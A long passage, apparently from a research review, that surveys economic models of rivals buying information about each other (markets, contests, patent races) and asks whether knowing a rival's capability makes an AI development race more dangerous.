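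Pavan and Tirole study espionage between players who can buy a more precise view of each other's private information. A player always has a stronger incentive to spy when the other expects to be spied on. The other player's own spying weakens that incentive if the players want to match each other's actions, and strengthens it if they want to differ. So spying by one side does not always provoke spying by the other.

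Traps can arise even when interests are closely aligned. In Tirole's example, two players each want to match both an unknown quantity and the other's action. The quantity is equally likely to be $-a$ or $a$, and players lose the square of each mismatch. If neither learns the quantity, both choose 0 and lose $a^2$. If both learn it, they match perfectly and lose only the cost of learning, $c$. Both outcomes are equilibria when $c$ is between $a^2/2$ and $2a^2$. In the part of that range above $a^2$, learning is a trap because both players would do better if neither learned. Once $c$ falls below $a^2$, both do better informed, whereas the two developers never get back to a payoff of 6, however cheap monitoring becomes.

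Tirole proves that learning can't be self-fulfilling in this way in a two-player zero-sum game, but spending on information can still leave both players worse off. In an example that both papers use, learning a fact increases a player's winnings by 1 at the other's expense. If learning costs more than 1, neither learns and both get 0. If it costs 0.9, both learn, their gains cancel out, and each is 0.9 worse off. This loss is entirely the money spent on information, so it disappears when information is free.

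### Watching a rival's moves

The developers in the game learn about relative capability, but learning about conduct can also hurt both sides, for a different reason. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020), one player can pay for a chance to see the other's move before choosing. The watched player can pick one of two options or stay out. If both players pick the same option, the buyer gets 4 and the watched player loses 1. If they pick different options, the buyer gets 0 and the watched player gets 2. If the watched player stays out, both get 0.

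Without any information, both players choose between their options at random, and on average the buyer gets 2 and the watched player gets 0.5. If the buyer always sees the move, the watched player stays out and both get 0. Cheaper information helps the buyer at first. Under one price schedule that Young and Belmonte plot, the buyer's payoff rises from 2 to about 2.33, when the buyer has a one-in-three chance of seeing the move. As information gets cheaper still, the watched player stays out more often and the buyer's payoff falls toward 0. The buyer, like the firm that sees its competitor's output first, would gain from a believable promise not to look.

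This loss occurs because one developer withdraws, without either developer rushing. This mechanism fits cases where two developers could both gain from dealing with each other, for instance by sharing safety research, but one pulls out because the other can see too much of its work. It fits a race less well, since a developer usually can't leave a race without giving up most of what it hoped to win.

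Rivals don't always both acquire information, even when it is very cheap. *Cognitive Empathy in Conflict Situations* (Gauer and Kuzmics, 2017) considers rivals who can secretly learn each other's preferences, at a cost, in games like penalty kicks, where being predictable is a disadvantage. Even as the cost approaches zero, the probability that each side learns stays clearly between 0 and 1. If both always learned, each would randomize so that the other did equally well with any choice, and the information would be useless to both. The two developers behave differently from these rivals because a developer that knows the gap always knows which pace is best.

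### Changes that would overturn the result

Several features of the game make it more likely that information lowers payoffs. One is that developers use information only to choose a pace. Suppose that knowing they are far apart also helped them plan, for example because the follower could move to another market, and that this gave each an extra $b$ on average. At even odds, free information would then give each developer $4+b/2$, which is more than 6 if $b$ is above 4.

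The example also assumes that the information is perfectly accurate. Suppose instead that a free public indicator is right 60% of the time, and that a close race is as likely as not. The indicator then changes nothing, because when it points to a close race, the probability of one is only 0.6, below the 5/8 at which developers start to rush. An indicator that is right 80% of the time does more harm than a perfect one. Both developers rush whenever it points to a close race, even when it is wrong, and each averages 3.8 instead of 4. Rough benchmarks could therefore be harmless, while better but still imperfect ones could cause unnecessary rushing.

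Dividing races into "close" and "far apart" is crude. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a continuous gap instead. If both sides pause, the frontrunner wins with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}},$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability and $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the technology is. With no lead, $P$ is one half. A lead equal to $\sigma$ raises it to 0.73, and a lead three times as large raises it to 0.95. The same lead is therefore less decisive when the technology is more uncertain, and a developer that learns the gap exactly may still not know whether rushing would pay.

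The assumption that developers far apart hold back is the most doubtful. The 6 they receive is an average, and a follower who learns that it is behind may respond differently from a leader who learns that it is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which participants' choices to develop unsafely depended on their position and on what had happened earlier. This finding came from exploratory analyses, after the two preregistered hypotheses had failed, so it is suggestive at best. But if followers do rush, learning about a large gap could be as dangerous as learning about a small one. If developers would rush whether the gap was large or small, and whatever they knew, monitoring could not make them less restrained.

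The game also ends after one round. Developers that meet repeatedly can use information about a rival's past conduct to decide how to respond, which isn't possible here.

### Adding an enforceable limit

Suppose a regulator or a binding agreement imposes a penalty $F$ on any developer that rushes when the two are close. If $F$ is more than 3, a developer that rushes alone gets less than $9-3=6$, so it does better by holding back. Holding back is also better against a rival that rushes, since $2-F$ is below 0. Both developers therefore hold back whether they are close or far apart, and neither has any reason to spy on the gap. Each gets $6-k$, where $k$ is its share of the cost of checking.

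The information the developers used to decide when to rush now helps establish when the limit applies. At even odds, the limit is better for both developers than free monitoring without one if $k$ is less than 2. It is still slightly worse than mutual ignorance, but ignorance may no longer be possible once spying is cheap. At $q=0.8$ the limit is far better than either alternative, since ignorance gives each developer only 1.6 and free monitoring 2.8. Under the limit, every reduction in the checking cost $k$ raises both payoffs by the same amount.

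To impose the penalty, however, someone has to see conduct as well as capability. A report that two developers are close doesn't show whether either is rushing. If inspectors catch a rusher with probability $d$ and wrongly penalize a restrained developer with probability $f$, the condition becomes

$$(d-f)F>3 .$$

If inspectors catch 80% of rushers and wrongly accuse 10% of restrained developers, the penalty has to be about 4.3. At even odds, wrongful penalties then lower each developer's payoff by about 0.2 on average. If inspectors catch only a third of rushers and never accuse anyone wrongly, the penalty has to exceed 9, which is more than a rusher could win.

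A weak penalty can be worse for the developers than none. If inspectors catch every rusher but the penalty $F$ is only 1.5, rushing in a close race is still the best choice whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore rush and are penalized, and each gets 0.5 instead of 2. A developer deciding whether to accept inspections would therefore need to know how large and how certain its rivals' penalties would be, and how much the inspectors would reveal about its own work.

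## What happens when firms learn about rivals in markets, contests and patent races?

Economists have modeled many kinds of competition in which firms can pay for information. Cheaper information hurts the firms in some of these models and helps them in others. The two-developer game is unusual because rivals can learn how close they are to each other. In most published models, firms learn about outside conditions such as demand, and in only a few can one firm see another's progress or spending.

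### Learning about the market

When firms compete on quantity, each decides how much to produce, and their total output sets the price. *Secret Information Acquisition in Cournot Markets* (Hauk and Hurkens, 1997) analyzes two such firms with no production costs, where the price equals the level of demand minus total output. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 60 or 120, and either firm can pay $c$ to find out which before it produces.

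If neither firm learns, each produces 30 and earns 900 on average. If only one learns, it produces 15 when demand is low and 45 when it is high, which earns 1,125 before the cost. Its rival still earns 900. If both learn, each produces 20 or 40 and earns 1,000. When each firm can see whether the other has bought the research, the outcomes are:

| Cost of learning | Who learns | Profit after the cost |
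|---|---|---|
| Above 225 | Neither | 900 each |
| 100 to 225 | One firm | $1{,}125-c$ for that firm, 900 for its rival |
| Below 100 | Both | $1{,}000-c$ each |

A fall in the cost of research can hurt one of the firms. At a cost of 101, only one firm buys the research, and it earns 1,024. At 99 its rival buys it too, and each earns 901. But neither firm ever earns less than the 900 it would earn if both were uninformed. An informed firm still produces 30 on average, so its research doesn't hurt a rival whose output is constant.

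Secrecy makes the second firm's research less valuable. When demand is high, a firm that thinks only it is informed produces 45 instead of 40, which leaves less of the market to a rival that has secretly learned the same thing. The rival gains only 56.25 from learning, so at costs between 56.25 and 100 there can be an equilibrium in which only one firm learns.

Hauk and Hurkens also let firms choose how precise their research is. Firms buy less research and earn more when rivals can't see what they buy. When rivals know that a firm is well informed, they respond more cautiously to their own research, so their output becomes easier to predict. This gives every firm a reason to buy more research when rivals can see the purchase.

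But secrecy can also hurt the player who might learn. In an example that Hauk and Hurkens take from Levine and Ponssard, a player can find out which of two games is being played. If the opponent can see whether the player looks, the player chooses not to look and gets an average payoff of 3.2. If the opponent can't see, it assumes the player has looked and changes its move accordingly. The player's payoff then falls to 1, while the opponent's rises from 2 to 3.

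When firms compete on price, the result depends on whether they learn about demand or costs. *How Does Competition Affect Incentives for Market Research?* (Ahmed and Shopp, 2023) studies two firms that secretly buy research on demand for similar but not identical products. Both firms' profits rise when either becomes better informed. An informed firm charges more when demand is strong, which lets its rival charge more too, and better information also helps the rival predict that price. Customers lose because the firms use their information to extract more from them.

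*Cost uncertainty is bliss* (2005) finds the opposite for two firms that are about to price a new product and don't know a cost they will both face. If the products are close substitutes, the uncertainty softens price competition and raises expected profits. Buyers are better off when the firms know the cost. This result comes closest to the claim that rivals earn less as learning gets cheaper, but the firms learn about a shared cost, not about each other. When competition is intense and information is cheap or even free, identical firms choose to acquire different amounts of it, so a lower price for information doesn't necessarily make both firms fully informed.

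### Refusing free information

A firm may also turn down better information because it would attract imitators. In the model of Rasmusen and Yoon (2010), in *First versus Second-Mover Advantage with Information Asymmetry*, two firms each enter one of two markets, now or later. The larger market is worth $y$ to a firm that has it alone and the smaller is worth $x$. If both firms enter the same market, each earns a fraction $\alpha$ of what a single firm would. Only one firm has a signal about which market is larger. The signal is right with probability $p$, and the rival knows $p$ but not the signal. If the informed firm enters first, the rival copies it when

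$$p \ge \frac{y-\alpha x}{(y-x)(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $y=10$, $x=4$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the threshold is about 0.79. A firm whose signal is right 75% of the time can enter first without being copied, and expects 8.5. A firm with a perfect signal would earn only 6 by entering first, because the rival would copy it. So it waits, the rival waits too, and they end up entering at the same time, with the rival guessing. The informed firm then expects 8, less than the 8.5 it could expect with the poorer signal.

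The comparison assumes that the firm with the poorer signal enters first. If its rival enters first, the firm expects only 7. As in the card game, the loss also depends on the rival knowing how well informed the firm is.

### Learning what a prize is worth

In many contests, losers don't recover what they spent. Economists often model these as all-pay auctions, in which everyone pays their own bid and the highest bidder wins. Morath and Münster (2013), in *Information acquisition in conflicts*, study how much contestants will pay to learn what winning is worth to them. They compare the highest costs at which contestants choose to learn with the "first best" cutoffs, the highest costs at which learning is worthwhile overall. If rivals see the decision to learn but not the findings, contestants' cutoffs are too high. If rivals see both or neither, the cutoffs match the first best.

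For example, suppose a prize is worth either 16 or 32 to each of two contestants, with even odds and independently of each other. At first neither knows its own value, so each treats the prize as worth 24. They compete away its whole value, so each averages a payoff of 0.

If one contestant learns its value in secret, it can bid nothing when the value is 16 and bid 24 when the value is 32. This earns 8 half the time, so learning is worth 4. If the rival sees the decision to learn, learning is worth 5, because the rival lowers its average bid from 12 to about 9. Someone who could award the prize to whoever valued it most would pay at most 4 for the information, because it raises the winner's average value from 24 to 28. If the information costs between 4 and 5, the contestant therefore buys it only because the rival will see the purchase.

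Learning that is excessive by this standard doesn't have to hurt the contestants. When one contestant visibly learns its own value, the other's average payoff rises from 0 to 2. If information is free and both learn their own values, each gets an average payoff of 4. They gain because knowing their values makes the contest less even.

### Private and common values

The previous example has private values, meaning that the prize can be worth more to one contestant than to the other. If each contestant already knows its own value, learning the other's leaves its average payoff at 4.

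With a common value, the prize is worth the same to both contestants, but neither knows exactly how much. Suppose each has a clue equally likely to be 8 or 16, and the prize is worth the sum of the two clues. If they keep their clues private, a contestant with the higher clue gains 4 on average and one with the lower clue gains nothing, so each expects to gain 2 before seeing the clues. If they can share the clues freely and accurately, both know exactly what the prize is worth and neither has an advantage. They then bid away its full value, so each expects to gain nothing and is worse off than if the clues had stayed private.

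Learning a rival's private value also has no effect on average in a contest where spending more only improves the odds. In Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, and its value is equally likely to be low or high. With values of 16 and 32, total effort is:

| What the prize is worth | Each knows only its own value | Both values are known |
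|---|---:|---:|
| 16 to both | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 16 to one, 32 to the other | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| 32 to both | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Average | 11.3 | 11.3 |

When contestants learn how much each of them values the prize, evenly matched contestants put in more effort and unevenly matched ones put in less. These effects cancel exactly, so average effort stays the same. The chances of winning don't change either, so average payoffs also stay the same. Wärneryd notes that average effort does change when the prize has a common value to the contestants.

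### Seeing a rival commit

Wärneryd also examines conduct by letting one contestant see the other's effort before choosing its own. Suppose both know that the prize is worth 16 to the weaker contestant and 32 to the stronger. If they choose at the same time, the weaker's average payoff is 1.8 and the stronger's is 14.2. If the weaker goes first and the stronger watches, the weaker spends 2 and the stronger spends 6, and their payoffs rise to 2 and 18. If the stronger goes first, it spends 16 and the weaker gives up, which leaves the stronger with 16 and the weaker with 0. Wärneryd describes work by Baik and Shogren in which contestants who can choose when to commit settle on the weaker going first.

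This benefit can disappear if watching costs anything. Wärneryd relays an argument by Morgan and Várdy that in equilibrium the second contestant already expects the right level of effort from the first, so it has no reason to pay to check. The first contestant then knows that its effort won't be seen, so it can't influence the second by committing to it. Wärneryd leaves open whether this is a real insight or a flaw in the idea of equilibrium. If the argument is right, a small charge for observing conduct could reduce both contestants' payoffs by much more than the charge.

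### Revealing progress in a research race

Patent races come closer to AI development because firms in them learn how far a rival has got. In Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. They choose their effort continuously, and more effort makes a breakthrough likelier but costs increasingly more. The difficulty of the research is $r'=\alpha r/v$, where $\alpha$ scales the cost of effort, $r$ is the rate at which firms discount the future and $v$ is the value of the patent. If each firm can see the other's progress, Kocourek's equations give these levels of effort when $r'=0.1$:

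| The firm's own progress | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---:|---:|
| No breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

News of a rival's breakthrough discourages a firm that hasn't had one, but makes a firm that has had one work about 50% harder. A firm therefore gains by revealing its breakthrough only if its rival is probably still behind and likely to stay behind. Kocourek assumes that a firm can prove its success without giving away any technology, and finds that firms reveal at once when research is hard and never when it is easy. When the difficulty is intermediate, each firm would like the other to reveal first. Once one firm has revealed its breakthrough, the other never reveals its own.

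Firms do better when revelation is voluntary than when each always sees the other's progress. Complete secrecy is also better for them than full visibility if $r'$ is below about 0.146. This supports the idea that rivals can lose by seeing each other more clearly, but in Kocourek's comparison, average payoffs under all these arrangements are within about half a percent of each other.

According to Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), Kocourek and Kováč's *Revealing private information in a patent race* (2026) shows when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. In Ding's own model of AI laboratories, news of progress can instead encourage a rival to continue, because the rival can still catch up.

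*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim discoveries, which slows innovation overall because others can't build on them. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff and colleagues, studies firms that each have some evidence about a risky project and compete to invest in it first. If the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, they compete away all the gains whether or not they disclose their evidence. If some disclose more than others, a policy that pushes all of them to disclose more can backfire.

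### Revealing research spending

Firms can also commit in advance to reveal how much they spend on research. Baik and Kim (2025) study this choice for two firms. Ding reports that both firms commit to transparency whether they compete on quantity or price.

But both firms may choose transparency and still be worse off for it. Suppose two firms compete on quantity, the price minus their initial unit cost is 100 minus total output, and either can cut its unit cost by $x$ by spending $x^2$ on research. A firm's profit then depends on who discloses:

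| | Rival hides its spending | Rival discloses its spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm hides its spending | 1,200 | 612 |
| Firm discloses its spending | 1,429 | 1,020 |

Each firm earns more by disclosing its research spending, whether or not its rival discloses, yet both would earn more if neither did. A rival produces less when it sees that a firm has cut its costs, so disclosure encourages each firm to overspend on research. In this example, each firm spends 816 on research when both disclose and 400 when neither does. Ishinagi and Oh (2019), in *Disclosure of Investment Information in Multiple Markets*, also find that firms competing on quantity invest more aggressively when rivals can see their investment.

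Price competition reverses the incentive. When a firm visibly cuts its costs, its rival responds by lowering prices, so firms that disclose have a reason to do less research. When both do less, prices stay higher and both can profit from transparency.

### What firms do with rivals' filings

The most direct field evidence comes from records of companies reading each other's financial reports. In *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020) used the server logs of EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings. They traced internet addresses to their corporate owners to see which firms downloaded which rivals' filings. Their data cover 579 searching firms from 2004 to 2015, with 252,370 observations, each for one pair of firms in one year.

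An increase of one standard deviation in downloading went with a rise of more than 50% in the odds that the searching firm would acquire the other within a year. Heavier downloading also predicted that firms would move their capital and research spending closer to that of the rivals they read about. They tended to make their products less like those of close competitors, but more like those of firms whose products had been less similar.

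It is less clear whether the reading caused these decisions. To test why firms search, Bernard and colleagues use two outside shocks, the US government budget cuts of 2011–2013 and reductions in import tariffs. Firms hit by either shock had fewer investment opportunities, and they reduced their downloads more than other firms did. This is good evidence that investment opportunities lead firms to look at rivals, but it doesn't show how looking affects their decisions. A company that has already decided on a takeover would read its target's filings anyway. The filings were also free throughout the period, and the results cover investment and acquisitions, not profits.

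The launch of EDGAR, which put filings online from 1993, is closer to a fall in the cost of monitoring. Richter (2024), writing for the University at Buffalo, describes a study finding that public firms invested less in innovation once the database included them. This fits the idea that firms do less research when rivals can easily read about it. But EDGAR also made filings easier for investors to read, and lower spending on innovation doesn't necessarily mean lower profits.

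In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some medical devices and published 6 million adverse event reports that it had withheld. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, find that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. Most of the fall came from firms reacting to news about competitors' products, and less from firms losing the ability to keep problems with their own products private. This may not have hurt patients, if the reports steered firms away from devices that were more dangerous than the firms had thought.

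### How AI development compares

Whether better information hurts rivals depends partly on whether it makes them think they are more evenly matched. In Kocourek's race and Wärneryd's contest, firms compete hardest when they know they are level. Leading AI developers may well be close enough for this to matter, but AI has no single patent that ends the race. Kocourek cites Hörner's model of a race that never ends, in which a firm earns money while it is ahead. In that model, firms don't always compete hardest when they are closest. AI development looks more like this race, so learning that the gap is small might cause less rushing than patent models imply.

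Common values are probably a greater concern than private ones. Each developer has private evidence about how far AI can speed up AI research, and much of it bears on what winning would be worth to all of them. If they pooled this evidence, they could lose the advantages they now get from knowing different things, like the contestants who share their clues. A company's own costs or customers are closer to a private value, and rivals could learn about them without necessarily competing harder.

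Developers' incentives also depend on what they can see of each other's conduct. They commit to data centers long before they use them, and outsiders can see the buildings. If a visible commitment persuades rivals to build less, each developer has a reason to overbuild, as in the example of disclosed research spending. That reason disappears if rivals respond by matching the commitment. Developers also compete on the price of access to their models, where better knowledge of demand could raise all their profits.

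Most of these models are a poor guide to how much inspection would hurt an AI developer, because they omit two things. The first is the risk that inspection reveals technical secrets. Kocourek's firms can prove a breakthrough without revealing how they achieved it, whereas Anthropic redacted METR's assessment because some of the details could have helped competitors. The second is an accident that would hurt both rivals. Only Ding's model includes one, so in the others a firm that learns something and slows down gains no safety from doing so.

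## Does knowing a rival's capability make an AI race more dangerous?

Models of AI races include the risk of an accident, which most economic models of competition leave out. A developer can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and if this leads to a disaster, everyone suffers. In these models, learning a rival's capability can make a disaster more or less likely, depending mainly on how much a small lead improves a developer's chance of winning.

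### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability $x$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. It then chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $x-s$ finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

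The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of $\mu$ determines how much a team gains by dropping safety precautions. If $\mu$ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions will beat any rival that keeps all of its own. If $\mu$ is 10, dropping them all makes up for a capability gap of only a tenth of the full range.

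### What each team knows

Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium for three levels of information. With two teams, the winner's safety is as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

| What the teams know | Safety of the winner |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | $\mu/(2e)$ |
| Only their own capability | $x/(1+e)$, where $x$ is the winner's capability |
| Both capabilities | $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's lead |

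A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. If it lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But its AI is more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/2$. The gain and the loss are equal when $s=\mu/(2e)$.

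A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is, because a strong team will probably win without cutting corners.

When both capabilities are public, the stronger team wins, but its precautions depend on how close the other team is. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would choose a level just below 0.2 and win, because a nearly 20% chance of success is better than the payoff of 0 it gets by losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the follower could overtake only by giving up every precaution. If the teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

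With less enmity, the follower gets some benefit if the leader succeeds safely, so it is less willing to risk a disaster to overtake. The leader can then take more safety precautions with the same lead.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability and enmity | Neither capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities public |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
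| $\mu=2$, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $\mu=10$, $e=1$ | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| $\mu=0.5$, $e=0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the race is safest when no team knows any capability, including its own. They argue that this case is realistic because researchers may know their own resources but not how hard AI is to build. The last two columns are the relevant comparison for monitoring, since a developer that watches its rivals usually already knows something about its own capability. In the first row, most of the increase in risk comes from teams learning their own capability, and learning the rival's adds only about 8 percentage points.

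Publicity has a larger relative effect in the second row because the winner is reckless under different conditions when information is public. With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. With public information, the winner is reckless if the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. As $\mu$ grows, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

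In the third row, publishing capabilities makes the race safer. Capability matters little in this case, so teams that know only their own capability cut safety heavily even when their rival is well behind. When capabilities are public, a team with a clear lead can cut safety less, and moderate enmity limits how much the follower cuts. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, publishing capabilities reduces the risk as long as $\mu$ is below about 1.7.

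With five competing teams instead of two, the risks in the first row become 60%, 67% and 67%, so publishing capabilities makes almost no difference.

### The prize for edging ahead

Armstrong and colleagues' result relies heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. When two teams are level, the smallest cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, compares this jump to a cliff in the payoffs. A team therefore always gains by cutting safety slightly more than the other team.

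The post replaces the cliff with a chance of winning that changes gradually. Let $s_1$ be a team's own safety and $s_2$ its rival's. Moving resources from safety to speed then pays only if

$$\frac{\text{relative fall in own safety}}{\text{relative rise in chance of winning}} \;<\; 1-\frac{(1-e)\,s_2}{s_1}.$$

Suppose both teams have a safety level of 0.9, enmity is 0.5 and each team has an even chance of winning. The right-hand side is then 0.5. A shortcut that raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative rise of 2%, is worthwhile only if it lowers safety by less than 1%, which keeps it above about 0.891. A team facing a much more careful rival may have no reason to take shortcuts, because the rival's victory could be worth more to that team than its own.

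This also helps explain why information is dangerous in the original model. When a team is uncertain about its rival's capability, it can't tell whether a small cut in safety would put it ahead, so its estimated chance of winning rises gradually as it cuts safety. Publishing both teams' capabilities removes that uncertainty and makes the change abrupt. If luck already makes the chance of winning change gradually, publishing capabilities doesn't have this effect.

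A commenter on the post argues that real AI races mostly lack such cliffs, because nobody can be sure who will win and a developer that comes second can still earn a lot, so a little more information about rivals is probably harmless. Another commenter replies that the pressure to cut corners comes mainly from the steady rewards for slightly better AI, which let a company hire more researchers and grow. Those rewards would remain in a race without cliffs, so such a race can still be dangerous.

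### When luck can decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into Armstrong and colleagues' model. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. Each still has a performance of $k=x-s$, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. State $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

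$$P_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-m(k_i-k_j)]}.$$

The parameter $m$ measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. At $m=0$, the winner is random. In the limit as $m$ goes to infinity, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes the original one.

Revealing both capabilities has two opposing effects, as in the two-developer game: states that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close give up safety to get ahead. How much they give up depends on $m$. If two states know they are exactly level, the equations imply that each chooses a safety level of

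$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{2}{me}\right).$$

They therefore keep all their precautions as long as $m$ is at most $2/e$, even though each knows that the other is about as capable as it is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example uses $\mu=1.44$ and enmity of 0.9. With both capabilities public, solving the model for different values of $m$ gives approximately:

| Decisiveness, $m$ | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety when exactly level | Overall risk of disaster |
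|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 3% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 55% |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 49% |

The risk falls slightly at the end because a leader no longer needs a margin against bad luck and a careless follower can't win by chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when each state knows only its own capability, the risk rises steadily with decisiveness, approaching 49% in this example. Making capabilities public lowers the risk when $m$ is below 6 and raises it when $m$ is above 6, though the increase almost disappears as $m$ becomes very large. The risk when no state knows even its own capability is never higher than when each knows only its own.

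A race at the crossover point is already quite decisive. At $m=6$, a state that dropped all its precautions would beat an equally capable rival that kept all of them more than 99% of the time. In their plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information about capabilities is harmful only in highly decisive races, and that otherwise it is better to reveal capabilities.

This assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, for example because a trailing developer could still cause an accident. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer, and the risk rises at all three levels of information.

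### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues use history to illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated their production, and it responded with a rapid buildup. By 1961 it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. In contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead. It sped up its own satellite program and launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

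These cases show that governments respond to what they believe about their rivals, but are weak evidence about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, and they mostly show how fast states built things, not how many precautions states dropped. Soviet boasts also gave rivals false information, which is worse than the uncertainty without deception in the model.

The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to build one. It later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Greater certainty about success probably sped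 up the project, but the war gave the United States strong reasons for secrecy and haste anyway.

Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when success depends on finding ideas that work, and more decisive near the end. Several AI companies currently earn money from similar products, so a small lead isn't fully decisive. But if AI speeds up AI research enough, a small lead could grow quickly, and publishing capabilities could become more informative and more dangerous at the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

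### Disaster risk and payoffs

Both models calculate the risk of disaster, but it is easy to work out what developers gain or lose. With two equally placed teams, a safe outcome gives 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to the loser, and each team is equally likely to be either. If the risk of disaster is $R$, each team's average payoff before it learns anything is therefore

$$(1-R)\left(1-\frac e2\right).$$

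Information lowers both teams' payoffs when it raises the risk and increases them when it reduces the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, each team's payoff is 0.50 when neither capability is known, 0.33 when each team knows only its own, and 0.29 when both are public. With $\mu=0.5$ and $e=0.5$, publishing both capabilities raises each team's payoff from 0.17 to 0.25.

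Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore supports the claim that rivals can all be worse off when they know more about each other's capabilities, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model limits that claim to fairly decisive races. Neither model includes the cost of monitoring or lets teams decide whether to pay it. The close match between safety and payoffs also depends on the teams having nothing else to lose from publicity, such as profits lost when rivals copy them.

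For a team that already knows its own capability, the effect of making capabilities public may differ from the average effect. In the first example, a team in the lower half of the range expects the same payoff either way, so the whole loss falls on the stronger teams. The strongest possible team expects 1 if capabilities stay private, because it is sure to win and can take every precaution. If they become public, it expects only 0.75, because its rival may turn out to be close behind and force it to cut safety.

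### Racing for a prize with negative value

Developers may also race when they would all prefer that nobody won. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In their model, dividing the same total resources among more firms leads the firms to favor speed over safety more, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

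This is possible because a firm that drops out can still be harmed by a disaster that another firm causes. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that lowers each firm's payoff by 100, and safe success is worth 15 to the winner. Winning has an expected value of $0.8\times15-0.2\times100=-8$. But if a rival will build equally dangerous AGI, a firm that stays out expects $-20$. It would rather win, although it would most prefer that nobody built AGI and everyone got 0. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

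*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument further, claiming that a catastrophe that would hit both rivals cancels out of each one's decision, so even an enormous danger doesn't stop the race. That is true if one of them is certain to go first and the danger is the same whichever does, but not if a developer can lower the total danger by slowing down, as one with a good lead can in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a high enough risk rules out a permanent race, although hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to maintain a shared slower pace.

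Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result is about payoffs and market structure, and doesn't show that information makes firms race. Firms that are already racing, like the uninformed developers who rush in the two-developer game, have less restraint to lose when monitoring gets cheaper. In the model, a firm can also commit to a slower, safer approach, which leads its rivals to slow down and can leave all the firms better off. Rivals probably need to see the firm's conduct to believe such a commitment.

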